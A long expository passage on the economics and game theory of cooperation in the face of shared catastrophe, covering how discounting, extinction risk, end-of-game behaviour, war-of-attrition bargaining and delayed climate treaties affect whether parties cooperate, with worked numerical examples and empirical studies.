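Suppose the degraded state brings −6 a year and lasting cooperation brings 1. Players with a discount factor of 0.95 are still in a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.98 they are in a stag hunt, in which each cooperates if it expects the other to. At 0.99 cooperating is best whatever the other player does, so there is no longer a dilemma. This is the "comedy" of the title, in contrast to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource.

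Even a perfectly patient player would not cooperate with a partner who always defects unless the degraded state were worse than about −4. Cooperating alone only halves the yearly chance of collapse, from 2% to 1%, and the player loses 2 a year in the meantime. The collapse still comes, after 100 years on average instead of 50.

More players make the problem harder because each controls a smaller share of the risk. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same calculation gives a first threshold of about −21 for ten players, compared with −1 for two. Barfuss and colleagues found that in large groups the critical loss grows in proportion to the number of players. It also no longer depends on how much the common pool multiplies contributions, since a member of a large group gets almost none of its own contribution back.

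The model may help explain why polarised beliefs about climate change can threaten an agreement. In the two-player version with a discount factor of 0.99, a country that expects a payoff of −4 after a collapse will cooperate only if it thinks its neighbour will too. A neighbour that expects nothing worse than −0.5 will defect. The worried country then defects as well, although its view of the danger has not changed.

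An unavoidable hazard can undo the effect of patience on cooperation. If the two players also face a 4% yearly chance that something else will end everything, their effective discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.95. The degraded state must then be about nine times as bad as it would need to be without that hazard before either player has reason to cooperate with a cooperative partner.

Collapse need not last for thousands of years to have some of this effect. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied simulated agents that learn by trial and error. In one of their games, helping a partner costs c and gives the partner a benefit of b_A in a productive environment or b_B in a degraded one. Any defection degrades the environment for the next round, and mutual cooperation restores it. Defecting once saves c but reduces the partner's help in the next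 round from b_A to b_B. Cooperation in both states is therefore stable if

δ > c/(b_A − b_B).

If cooperating has a cost of 1 and yields a benefit of 3 in the healthy environment and 1.5 in the degraded one, the discount factor must exceed two thirds to sustain cooperation. A mild, reversible environmental penalty does not resolve the dilemma. If the degraded environment still yields 2.5, cheating reduces later benefits by only 0.5, which is less than the cost it avoids, so no degree of patience is enough.

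### The Paradox of Doom

In all these models, people who care more about the future cooperate more. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that fear of extinction makes people care less about the future, and that a greater danger therefore weakens the incentive to prevent it.

The analysis begins with a person who cares only about their own consumption. Each year this person dies of ordinary causes with probability m, and humanity dies out with probability M. The person must survive both risks to consume anything next year, so the discount factor is (1 − m)(1 − M). Because the person is selfish, it makes no difference to them whether everyone else dies too.

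The next case is the head of a family who values descendants' consumption as much as their own. Deaths reduce the family by a factor of 1 − m each year, but births at a rate b enlarge it by a factor of 1 + b. The discount factor becomes

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b).

If births exactly replace deaths, then (1 − m)(1 + b) = 1 and only 1 − M is left. The head of the family may not live to enjoy what they save, but somebody in the family will, and that counts just as much. Extinction still lowers the factor because it removes all the heirs at once. A planner who counts everyone's welfare ends up with the same long-run factor.

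Suppose that m is 2% and that people's estimate of M rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. The selfish person's discount rate goes from about 2.1% to 3.1%, while the family's goes from 0.1% to 1.1%. Both rates rise by about one percentage point, but the family's becomes eleven times as large because the family had almost no other reason to be impatient. Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary version in which a child counts for less than a parent because it carries only half the parent's genes. Births then only partly offset ordinary deaths, and extinction still counts in full.

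Preventing extinction requires sacrifices now and brings benefits later. People who think extinction is likely give less weight to those later benefits, so they invest less in prevention, which makes extinction even more likely. Growiec and Prettner offer this paradox as one reason humanity neglects climate change, pandemics and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence.

This doesn't fully explain present neglect, because Growiec and Prettner write that governments behave as if M were about zero. People who think the danger is negligible can't be discounting the future because of it, so the paradox is more a warning about what might happen if they came to believe in the danger. The size of the effect would also depend on how impatient they already were. Growiec and Prettner leave other motives for discounting out of the model, but they note that macroeconomists typically use a rate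 of around 5% a year, and that experiments on individuals give an average of about 33%. An extra percentage point matters less when added to either rate.

They also allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk, since people can then approve it and become more patient at the same time. This is a large exception because preventive measures are meant to lower the risk. The paradox applies straightforwardly to saving, education and other investments that extinction would waste. Whether it applies to prevention depends on how much of the danger the measure removes and for how long.

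If each year of human survival is worth 1 and the future is discounted only for the risk of extinction, a constant risk of M per year makes the future worth about 1/M.

| Measure | Value of the future before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting hazard falls from 1% to 0.9% | 100 | 111 | 11 |
| Lasting hazard falls from 0.2% to 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| A 1% danger this year disappears; the later hazard is 0.2% | 495 | 500 | 5 |
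| A 10% danger this year disappears; the later hazard is 0.2% | 450 | 500 | 50 |

The first two measures each remove a tenth of a percentage point of risk, but the gain is 45 times as large in the safer world. The paradox holds in this comparison because most of what the first measure saves will be lost to the remaining 0.9% risk. The last two measures each remove a single present danger completely, and the gain is ten times as large when the danger is ten times as large.

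Ordinary impatience also weakens the paradox. With an additional discount rate of 2%, the future is worth roughly 1/(0.02 + M). The first two measures then add about 1.1 and 2.2, so the second is worth twice as much as the first instead of 45 times as much. Removing a lasting hazard is worth about 17 if the hazard was 1% and 4.5 if it was 0.2%, so the incentive again grows with the danger. The paradox is strongest for very patient people who can reduce a permanent risk only slightly.

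The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a similar result in *High risk, low reward*, though he asks how much prevention is worth regardless of who pays for it or how they feel about the future. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of 4 centuries if the risk is 20% and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

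Suppose that people could remove this century's risk entirely but could not affect the risk in later centuries. They would gain v, the value of one century, whatever the risk r is. A higher r means that they escape a greater danger now, but it also means that the future they save is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Cutting the risk by 10% in every century is worth more than making the same cut in this century alone, but when r is 20% it still adds only five ninths of the value of a century. These values rise if each century is better than the last, but they remain low when the risk is high. If the value of a century grows steadily, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half as much as the present century when r is 20%, and fifty times as much when r is 0.2%.

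Thorstad thinks the most promising way out is to suppose that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, as in the last row of the table above. He argues that the evidence for such a fall is poor. Much therefore depends on whether today's dangers are temporary.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even a constant risk could be much lower than the figures in this debate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Nicholas Stern had overestimated the yearly risk by at least a factor of ten. Someone who finds both estimates equally credible should use a figure much closer to the lower one. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, the future is worth either 1,000 or 10,000 years. The average is 5,500 years, the same as if the risk were known to be about 0.018%. Uncertainty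 about the risk therefore raises the expected value of the future, because most of that value comes from the cases where the risk is low.

### How people behave when they expect an end

People who expect the end might stop investing in the future, and they might also stop treating one another well. The theory separates these two effects, which are hard to tell apart in real life. A video game with a fixed closing date gives some evidence about both.

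*I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analysed records of 275 million actions by 81,174 players in a trial version of ArcheAge, an online game in which players build up characters, property and friendships. The trial ran for about eleven weeks, from December 2011 to February 2012, and everyone's characters and belongings disappeared when it closed.

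On their last day, players were much less likely than before to invest in their characters by completing quests, gaining levels or changing abilities. They did not generally turn on one another. The game counts killing a character of one's own race as murder. Murders became more common relative to permitted killings in the last third of the trial, but only 334 players committed one in the final two weeks. Players who stayed to the end sent more messages, exchanged more items and formed more small groups on their last day. The mood of public chat held steady or improved.

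Kang and colleagues compared these players, who stayed until the end, with others who had quit earlier by choice. Both groups stopped improving their characters, but the early leavers became more aggressive. Killing other players ranked sixth among the activities most likely to surge on their last day, and 48th for the players who stayed. So expecting to leave alone went with worse behaviour than expecting everyone to leave together. A theory of retaliation would not predict this difference, since neither group had anything left to fear.

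The comparison doesn't establish that facing an end together makes people kinder. The players who left early chose to go, perhaps because they were bored or angry, while those who stayed were probably more attached to the game and its players. Nobody died, and the developers had already run three such trials, so experienced players could expect another. The fall in investment is easier to interpret, because both groups showed it and players have no reason to level up a character they won't play again.

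In *Time Flies*, Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris summarise a 2012 experiment in which Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea had people play a prisoner's dilemma for exactly 60 seconds. Some made a single decision, some made one every second, and some could switch at any moment. Although everyone knew when the game would end, people cooperated more when they had more chances to respond to each other.

In 2015, Maria Bigoni and colleagues compared games that ended at a known time with games that ended at random. People cooperated more in longer games, as the shadow of the future predicts. But in 20-second games, they cooperated more when they knew when the game would end than when the end was random, the opposite of what backward induction implies.

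Fast retaliation is a likely reason. Suppose the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 accrue every second and a partner takes one second to respond to a defection. Defecting ten seconds before the end gains 2 in the first second and then loses 2 in each of the remaining nine. Defecting raises a player's total only in the last two seconds, so a player who doesn't reason all the way back from the end has little incentive to defect earlier.

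Cheikbossian and colleagues add that people may not know exactly which round of the game they are in. Suppose each player gets 4 points a round for mutual cooperation, 5 for cheating a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. A player tries to cheat in the last round but is equally likely to act one round early, on time or too late. Over the last two rounds, acting early brings 5 + 1, acting on time 4 + 5 and acting too late 4 + 4, an average of 7.67, compared with 8 for cooperating. A little confusion about timing can therefore sustain cooperation. Their explanation is so far a theory with a proposed experiment. It also suggests that a known end may do less harm when its date is approximate and retaliation is quick. This would not help much with emissions, where retaliation takes years, or with a generation that knew it was the last.

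Survey researchers have looked for the same effects among people who expect the actual world to end. In a study of American attitudes to climate policy, *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) argued that Christians who expect Jesus to return believe life on Earth will end at a fixed time, and so see less to gain from protecting it. In their 2006 sample, 76% of Republicans expected Jesus to return (quoted in Dolan, 2013, *Belief In Biblical End-Times Stifling US Climate Change Action*). With other factors held constant, this belief lowered the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act on global warming by more than 12%.

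A researcher who had spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians disputed this reading in Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*. The survey asked whether global warming was a problem that required immediate government action to prevent devastation and catastrophic loss of life. People could reject that statement because they doubted the science, disliked the word "catastrophic" or distrusted the government, and the researcher found plenty of such distrust in the interviews. The question about belief was also loose, asking only whether Jesus would return *someday*. Most interviewees had bank accounts, sent their children to college and saw no reason to stop planning. End-times belief seemed to cause indifference only among those who were passionate about it and thought the last days had begun.

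Barker and Bearce controlled for distrust of the media, as a stand-in for climate scepticism, but some other difference between believers and non-believers could still explain the gap. Their correlation fits the theory that expecting an end that can't be averted weakens cooperation, and the interviews suggest that the belief itself has an effect smaller than 12%.

In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) measured such beliefs in more detail. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 American adults from six groups: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and the nonreligious. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. The researchers also asked whether humans or a divine power would cause the end, how much personal influence respondents had over it, and whether it would be good or bad.

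The researchers then had each person read about one randomly chosen type of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who thought the end was near rated these risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw greater risk, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures.

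This pattern closely resembles the distinction between avertable and unavertable catastrophe. People who think that humans will cause the end can hope that humans will prevent it, while people who think it is part of a divine plan see nothing to prevent. The pattern also counts against a simple version of the Paradox of Doom, in which everyone who expects the end loses interest in stopping it. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also gave more support to extreme measures. Neither account explains this result, and the researchers admitted that it puzzled them.

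The associations remained when Billet and colleagues controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. They still can't show cause, because the researchers assigned the type of risk at random but not people's beliefs. Someone already alarmed about climate change, for example, may conclude from it that the end is near.

Respondents also lose nothing by agreeing with a drastic policy in a survey. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), an essay on an Oxford ethics blog, cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which 8% of people around the world said the apocalypse would come that December. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans, which they would never have to repay if the world ended. If so, many people who say they expect the end do not plan their lives around it, and surveys of such people may understate how a sincere belief would change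 behaviour.

Milinski's collective-risk game avoids both problems, because the experimenters set the danger and the players paid for safety with real money. More groups reached the target when the danger was greater, but the players knew exactly what they had to do and that it would work.

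## Why patient parties hold out for better terms

Unlike the players in Milinski's game, states that face a shared danger usually have to agree on a plan before carrying it out. There are many ways to write an arms, trade or environmental treaty, and states that would gain from any version can still disagree about which is best. Fearon argues that almost every attempt at international cooperation therefore starts with bargaining over the terms, and the problem of enforcing them comes afterward. Patience can prolong the bargaining even though it helps with enforcement.

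### Two deals and one prize

In Fearon's model, two states can cooperate under either of two deals, x and y. State 1 receives x a year under the first deal and y under the second, while state 2 receives 1 − x or 1 − y. Both x and y are between 0 and 1, and x is larger, so state 1 prefers deal x and state 2 prefers deal y. For example, x could be a trade agreement in which state 2 opens its market to a particular product, and y the same agreement without that concession. Until they agree, state 1 loses c₁ a year and state 2 loses c₂, so each would rather accept its worse deal than have none.

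Once they have chosen a deal, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A state that cheats gets a per year (a is greater than 1) until the other state can respond, which takes Δ years. After that the grim trigger applies, and the states go back to losing c₁ and c₂. Keeping the deal is worth z/r to state 1, and cheating is worth

[a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c₁e^(−rΔ)]/r.

State 1 keeps the deal if z/r is at least as large as this. Rearranging, and doing the same for state 2, gives the enforcement condition:

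rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)] and rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₂)/(a − (1 − z))].

As in any repeated prisoner's dilemma, deals are easier to enforce when states are patient and detect cheating quickly. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the state with the smaller share has more to gain from cheating. If a = 2, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10%, a state that receives half the benefit keeps the deal as long as the other would respond to cheating within 15.4 years, while a state that receives nothing keeps it only if the response would come within 12.5 years.

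The states contest the terms when they could enforce either deal. If only one deal meets that condition, they have nothing to bargain about, and if neither does, they have no reason to bargain seriously. Fearon models the contest as a war of attrition, in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to give in gets the worse deal. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied animal conflicts this way in 1974. According to *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022), economists have since applied the idea to strikes, rival technical standards and firms that each hope the other will leave a shrinking market.

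The winner gains x − y a year forever, so winning is worth (x − y)/r. Each year that state 1 waits, it loses c₁ and forgoes the y it would get by giving in. State 2 likewise loses c₂ and forgoes 1 − x.

If state 1 knew exactly when state 2 would give in, it would either wait until then or give in at once. In the equilibria with delay, neither can know, because each gives in at a random moment. The chance that state 2 gives in during the next instant must leave state 1 indifferent between waiting and conceding, so state 2's concession rate times the prize equals state 1's cost of waiting, y + c₁. The same reasoning applies the other way round, and the two rates are

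state 1: r(1 − x + c₂)/(x − y)

state 2: r(y + c₁)/(x − y).

The contest ends when either state gives in. The average delay is therefore 1 divided by the sum of the rates, or

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Fearon works through a case with x = 1, y = 0, both costs equal to 5 and a discount rate of 10%. Each state gives in at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the average delay is one year and the chance of agreement within a year is 63%. The table compares that case with other discount rates. Its last column again assumes a = 2.

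| Discount rate | Prize | Average delay | Agreement within a year | Slowest response to cheating that still protects the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.5 years | 86% | 6.3 years |
| 10% | 10 | 1 year | 63% | 12.5 years |
| 2% | 50 | 5 years | 18% | 63 years |

Patient states could therefore keep a deal even if cheating went unpunished for decades, but they take longer to agree on one because better terms are worth more to them.

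Patience also makes the contest more wasteful. Each state is always indifferent between waiting and conceding, so it can expect no more from the contest than from conceding at once, which is 0 in this example. At a discount rate of 10%, each state has an even chance of winning a prize of 10. That chance is worth about 4.5 after discounting for the delay, and the average loss from waiting is also about 4.5. Tossing a coin at the start would have been worth 5 to each state. At a rate of 2%, the coin toss would have been worth 25 to each, but the contest would still be worth 0.

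This is the worst case. In other equilibria, one state gives in at the start with some probability, or with certainty, and the average delay is shorter. If both states expect the same one to yield, they can avoid the contest altogether, but the model doesn't determine which one.

### Unequal costs and private information

When one state loses more by waiting than the other, the formulas imply that the state that loses less is more likely to concede first, which is hard to believe of real negotiators. This happens because state 1 has to concede just often enough to keep state 2 indifferent between waiting and conceding, so state 1's concession rate depends on state 2's losses. If state 1 loses 5 a year by waiting and state 2 loses 10, state 1 concedes at a rate of 1 and state 2 at a rate of 0.5, so state 1 concedes first two times out of three.

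Theorists have also disagreed about whether unequal parties would fight such a contest. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon concluded in 2022 that two firms with different exit values, facing uncertain market conditions, would never fight one in equilibrium. Décamps and colleagues found equilibria that this analysis had missed. In their example, one firm quits with some probability whenever the market falls to a particular level, which gives the other a reason to hold on.

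Fearon's second version of the model is more plausible on this point. Each state knows its own cost of waiting but not the other's, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. With x = 1 and y = 0, a state whose cost is c holds out until time

t(c) = (1/r) ln[c/(2(c − 1))].

At a discount rate of 10%, a state with a cost of 2 gives in immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 for about 17. Now the state that suffers less from waiting wins. Waiting also becomes evidence of a lower cost, because a state still holding out after four years must have a cost below 1.5.

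In Fearon's model, the contest ends when the less stubborn state quits. Under his strategies, this takes (1 − ln 2)/r on average, or about 0.31/r, which is three years at a discount rate of 10% and 15 years at 2%. Fearon gives the average delay as (ln 8 − 1)/r, or about 1.08/r, but that is when the more stubborn state would have quit. His conclusion still holds, because the delay grows as the discount rate falls. With the corrected delay, the contest uses up nearly all of the prize rather than all of it. At a rate of 10%, a state that does not yet know its own cost can expect about 0.8 from the contest, compared with 5 from a coin toss.

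### How long the deal will last

Some agreements are useful only for a while. Central banks may agree to support a currency through a crisis, for example, and have no further use for the agreement once the crisis is over. Fearon shows that states settle faster when the benefits will end sooner, because there is less time in which to enjoy better terms. In his numerical case the average delay is one year if the deal is useful for ever. It falls to about seven months if the benefits will end ten years from now, and to two months if they will end in two years. (Fearon sets aside the problem of a known last round.)

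The longer states expect a treaty's rules to last, the more they gain by holding out for favourable ones, which is a problem for anyone designing a permanent treaty. Fearon suggests two forces that may partly offset this. A lasting institution can make being blamed for a breakdown more politically damaging, and when many states negotiate, the others can exclude one that holds out. During the talks on the Single European Act, France and Germany repeatedly raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own when negotiations with Britain stalled. Like a higher discount rate, the risk of exclusion makes a state less willing to hold out, but only if the others can do without it.

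### Adding a catastrophe to the contest

The effect of a catastrophe on the bargaining depends on whether agreement would prevent it. Suppose first that the catastrophe ends everything at a rate of h a year whatever the states do. Later payoffs then count for less, and r + h replaces the discount rate r throughout Fearon's formulas. States therefore agree sooner. If r is 10% and h is 2%, each state in his numerical case gives in at a rate of 0.6 a year instead of 0.5, and the average wait for a concession falls from one year to 0.83. But the agreement is harder to enforce. If a = 2, the state with the worse deal now keeps it only if the other would respond to cheating within 10.4 years, down from 12.5.

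Now suppose that agreement would end the danger. If the catastrophe comes first, each state loses L compared with what it would have had by giving in. Waiting then costs each state 5 + hL a year, so its concession rate becomes

0.1(5 + hL).

With a hazard of 2% and a loss of 100, each state gives in at a rate of 0.7 a year. The contest lasts about 0.70 years on average, and the catastrophe comes before an agreement about 1.4% of the time. Other values give these results:

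| Discount rate | Yearly hazard | Loss to each state | Average length of contest | Chance that catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 100 | 0.70 years | 1.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 0.32 years | 3.2% |
| 10% | 2% | 1,000 | 0.20 years | 0.4% |
| 2% | 2% | 100 | 3.3 years | 6.7% |
| 2% | 2% | 500 | 1.6 years | 3.2% |

A worse catastrophe shortens the contest but leaves the states no better off. In the first row, each state expects to gain 4.6 from the chance of winning and to lose 3.3 from waiting and 1.3 from the catastrophe. The total is 0, the same as from giving in at once. If the loss from a catastrophe rises from 100 to 1,000, the catastrophe becomes less likely, but each state's expected loss from it roughly triples, to 3.9. The expected losses still cancel the expected gain, but more of them now come from the catastrophe.

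The last two rows separate two effects of patience. If the loss is 100 at either discount rate, patient states run nearly five times the risk of catastrophe that impatient ones do, because patience raises only the value of the prize. If the loss is instead 10 a year forever, it is worth 100 at a discount rate of 10% and 500 at 2%. Patient states then have more to lose from a catastrophe, but still run more than twice the risk.

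The result changes if waiting has no cost except the danger. Each state's concession rate is then rhL, and the catastrophe comes first with probability 1/(1 + 2rL), whatever the hazard is. For a loss of 100, this probability is about 5% at a discount rate of 10% and 20% at a rate of 2%. A safety measure that only halved the hazard would make the contest last twice as long and leave the overall chance of catastrophe unchanged. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) contains a related result about two parties in a confrontation whose risk of disaster grows as it continues. Under one of the paper's assumptions, the chance that they settle in time does not depend on the point at which disaster is likely to strike. Barry Nalebuff found a similar result in 1986.

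These calculations assume that both states know the hazard and the loss, and that either can end the danger by giving in. A government that doubts the danger will concede more slowly. If the harm builds up for years before anyone notices it, a concession may come too late.

### Evidence from arms control and trade

Fearon's main historical case is the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments expected to deal with each other for decades, so under the usual theory of repeated games, they should have found it fairly easy to cooperate once each could see what the other was doing.

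Monitoring was an obstacle at first. The Soviet Union refused to allow inspections in the 1950s, and American officials argued that no arms treaty would be enforceable without them. Nikita Khrushchev did not believe an American envoy's promise that inspectors would not spy. "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese," he said. In this period, as the model would predict, neither side bargained very seriously. Their first important treaty, in 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect without entering the other's territory. Reconnaissance satellites later allowed them to count each other's missiles, and the talks that led to the 1972 arms agreements were mainly about which missiles to include and how many each side could have.

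Fearon argues that a dispute over terms mattered even in the 1950s. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Like a party in a war of attrition, Dulles accepted the cost of the arms race because he expected the other side to give in first.

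The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, writing about the same period, concluded instead that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach. If he was right, there was no mutually beneficial deal to hold out over. Fearon replies that Eisenhower and Dulles did see the race as costly, and that their refusals make sense as part of a longer contest over how the Cold War would end. The memo supports this reading of Dulles's motives. But a single case can't show that patience causes delay, because that would require comparing patient governments with less patient ones.

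Fearon cannot measure governments' discount rates, so he compares disputes by how long the parties would expect an agreement to last. Border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement is supposed to be permanent, often drag on for years, as the dispute between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands has. States usually agree quickly on short-lived matters such as a joint intervention in currency markets. This fits the theory, but territory and control of a government are also more valuable and harder to divide. Factions in a civil war may also refuse a settlement because they expect the winner to break it.

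Negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks made their key concessions in 1967, just before the American government's negotiating authority expired. Negotiators in the Uruguay Round let the American deadline of December 1990 pass, obtained an extension, and let that pass too. Case studies of such talks seldom find that fear of cheating was the main obstacle. Fearon warns against reading too much into this, because states that expect cheating to ruin a deal rarely negotiate seriously, and those cases leave few records to study.

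A related idea has been tested statistically at least once. In *Rewarding Impatience* (2004), Lisa Blaydes applied a simple version of Fearon's model to OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, and argued that impatience can strengthen a country's bargaining position. An impatient country will cheat unless its share is large, so the others may have to give it more. Goodrich's *A Comment on 'Rewarding Impatience'* (2006) reported computer-related errors in the original analysis, and Blaydes defended her argument in *'Rewarding Impatience' Revisited* (2006). The OPEC data therefore support the theory only weakly.

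Patience can also harm negotiations when the parties' bargaining strength changes. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley models parties who repeatedly divide a resource. A party that will grow stronger cannot credibly promise to respect today's division later. The model predicts more waste when the parties are more likely to meet again, because the party growing stronger has more chances to break its promise.

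### Why not split the difference?

In Fearon's model, states can choose only x or y. Real negotiators can usually find something in between, and agreeing on it immediately would spare both sides the losses from delay. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that two parties who take turns making offers, and who know each other's preferences, should agree at once, however patient they are. Such models have trouble explaining why real talks so often drag on. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) tries to explain this by supposing that negotiators lose track of how far the talks have progressed.

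Fearon accepts that the option of compromise may make stand-offs less common, but argues that they can still occur when the parties do not know each other's limits. A party that could live without a deal may have to prove it by waiting longer than a desperate party would. If waiting does the parties little harm, proving this takes a longer wait, so patience again leads to delay.

The Coase conjecture, by contrast, predicts that delay will disappear as the parties lose less by waiting. A seller who does not know how much a buyer is willing to pay gains little by starting with a high price, because the buyer expects the seller to cut it soon. The seller therefore offers a low price at once. But this argument holds only if one side makes all the offers and only the other has private information. Fearon notes that when both sides make offers, some equilibria have hardly any delay and others have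 a great deal.

His strongest support comes from models in which negotiators try to look tough. In Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), two parties divide a dollar, and each might be an obstinate type who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A flexible party gains by imitating an obstinate one, because proposing a compromise reveals that it is flexible, and the other party then has reason to insist on its full demand. Abreu and Gul proved that if both parties can make offers often enough, proposing a compromise brings almost the same payoff as giving in, so bargaining with unlimited offers again becomes a war of attrition.

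Suppose that each party has a 10% chance of being obstinate, that an obstinate party demands 60 cents and that both discount the future at 10% a year. Each concedes at a rate of

0.1 × 0.4/(0.6 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.2 a year.

Half of these disputes last longer than 1.7 years. After 11.5 years every flexible party has given in, and the 1% of disputes in which both parties are obstinate never end. A flexible party expects a payoff worth 40 cents today, while an immediate equal split would give it 50 cents. At a discount rate of 2%, half of the disputes last longer than 8.7 years.

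Abreu and Gul also found that delay disappears as the chance that a party is obstinate goes to zero. In that limit, if obstinate parties could have a wide enough range of demands, the division depends on the discount rates, and the more patient party gets more. By the formula in Fanning and Wolitzky's survey *Reputational Bargaining* (2020), a party with a discount rate of 2% gets five sixths of the dollar when bargaining with one whose rate is 10%. The model therefore supports Fearon's conclusion only where negotiators have good reason to suspect that the other side will not compromise. That seems common enough in politics, if real voters favour selfish representatives, as voters did in the experiment by Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues.

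Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested this theory in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a laboratory experiment published in 2014. Some participants faced a computer programmed never to change its demand, and nobody knew whether their opponent was a computer or a person. People did imitate the computer's demands. They also made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts and took longer to agree, although Fanning and Wolitzky note that many still asked for an equal split.

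A good alternative to agreement can remove the reason to look tough. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that if each party would rather walk away than accept an obstinate opponent's terms, pretending to be obstinate only drives the other party off, and flexible parties settle at once. This remedy is often missing in talks about a common danger, because a state can look for other partners if it rejects a trade deal but can't leave a shared river or atmosphere.

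A mediator may help the parties reach a deal. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a mediator who asks each party privately whether it would accept a compromise and announces the deal only if both say yes. A party can then admit to being flexible without revealing it to an obstinate opponent. For this to work, the mediator must sometimes stay silent even when both have agreed, because otherwise a party that said yes would know from the silence that its opponent had refused.

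The danger may also come with a deadline instead of a steady yearly risk. In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, Fanning (2016) studied parties who must agree before a deadline that could arrive at any time within a known period. If obstinate parties stick to fixed demands, most agreements come either at the very start or close to the end of the period, when further delay becomes much riskier. Some parties run out of time. According to a Brown University profile, Fanning was strongly influenced by the summer of 2011, when Congress argued for weeks over the limit on federal borrowing and raised it just before the government would have defaulted.

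## How waiting for a later agreement changes behaviour now

Unlike the parties in a war of attrition, who only wait, governments that put off a climate treaty for ten years go on building power stations, setting fuel standards and issuing pollution permits. These choices affect what each government can demand once talks begin.

### Investing less before the talks

*Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) models two regions that choose their policies now and negotiate a binding treaty later. If the talks fail, each region will pollute as much as suits it. A numerical example with one of the paper's cost functions shows how the prospect of talks distorts the earlier choice.

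Two identical countries each start with one unit of dirty industry. Each can convert a fraction X of it to clean production now, at a cost of X²/2. Later, each can clean up a fraction Y of whatever is still dirty, at a cost of Y²/2 per unit. Each unit that remains dirty does 0.4 of damage to each country. A country acting alone counts only its own damage and cleans up 40% of its remaining dirty industry. Under a treaty, each country counts the damage to both, which is 0.8 per unit, and cleans up 80%.

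Each country converts industry now until converting one more unit would cost as much as it will save later. If the two countries agree on a treaty at once, each unit left dirty costs them jointly 0.32 in clean-up and 0.16 in damage, so they convert 48%. A country that expects never to negotiate faces 0.08 in clean-up and 0.24 in damage from its own pollution for each unit left dirty, so it converts 32%. If the countries will negotiate later and split the gains equally, each converts only 28%.

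| | Converted now | Final pollution per country | Total cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty agreed now | 48% | 0.10 | 0.365 |
| Treaty agreed later | 28% | 0.14 | 0.385 |
| No treaty ever | 32% | 0.41 | 0.432 |

Most of the fall from 48% to 28% comes from what Beccherle and Tirole call brinkmanship. If the talks failed, a unit of dirty industry would emit 0.6 and do 0.24 of damage to the other country. The other country will concede something to avoid that damage. With equal bargaining power, the polluter gains half of the 0.24, which lowers the share it converts by 12 points. The other 8 points come from "effort rebalancing". If the talks failed, the country would clean up less, so early conversion would save it 0.32 instead of 0.48. Because the country gets half the gains from a deal, it gives this difference of 0.16 half weight.

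A third effect, called raising the rival's cost, does not occur in this example but does when each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last. If the talks fail, a country with a lot of dirty industry is sure to pollute heavily. The other country's pollution then does more harm to itself, so it cuts back, which makes failed talks less harmful to the first country.

Small countries have little bargaining power, but they too have a reason for brinkmanship, because nearly all the harm from their pollution falls on other countries.

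In the example, a late treaty is still much better than none. Beccherle and Tirole show that pollution after a late treaty can exceed what it would have been without talks, but in the example this happens only if conversion is so cheap that countries would convert at least 94% of their industry anyway. The danger looks greater for pollution permits. A government that sells permits for future years commits itself to polluting more if talks fail, and buyers will pay a high price because they expect a treaty to make permits scarce. When demand for permits is linear and governments value pollution at what it earns their firms, these advance sales cancel the later treaty's entire reduction in pollution. Beccherle and Tirole therefore suggest that countries unable to agree on an ambitious treaty should at least agree to limit such sales.

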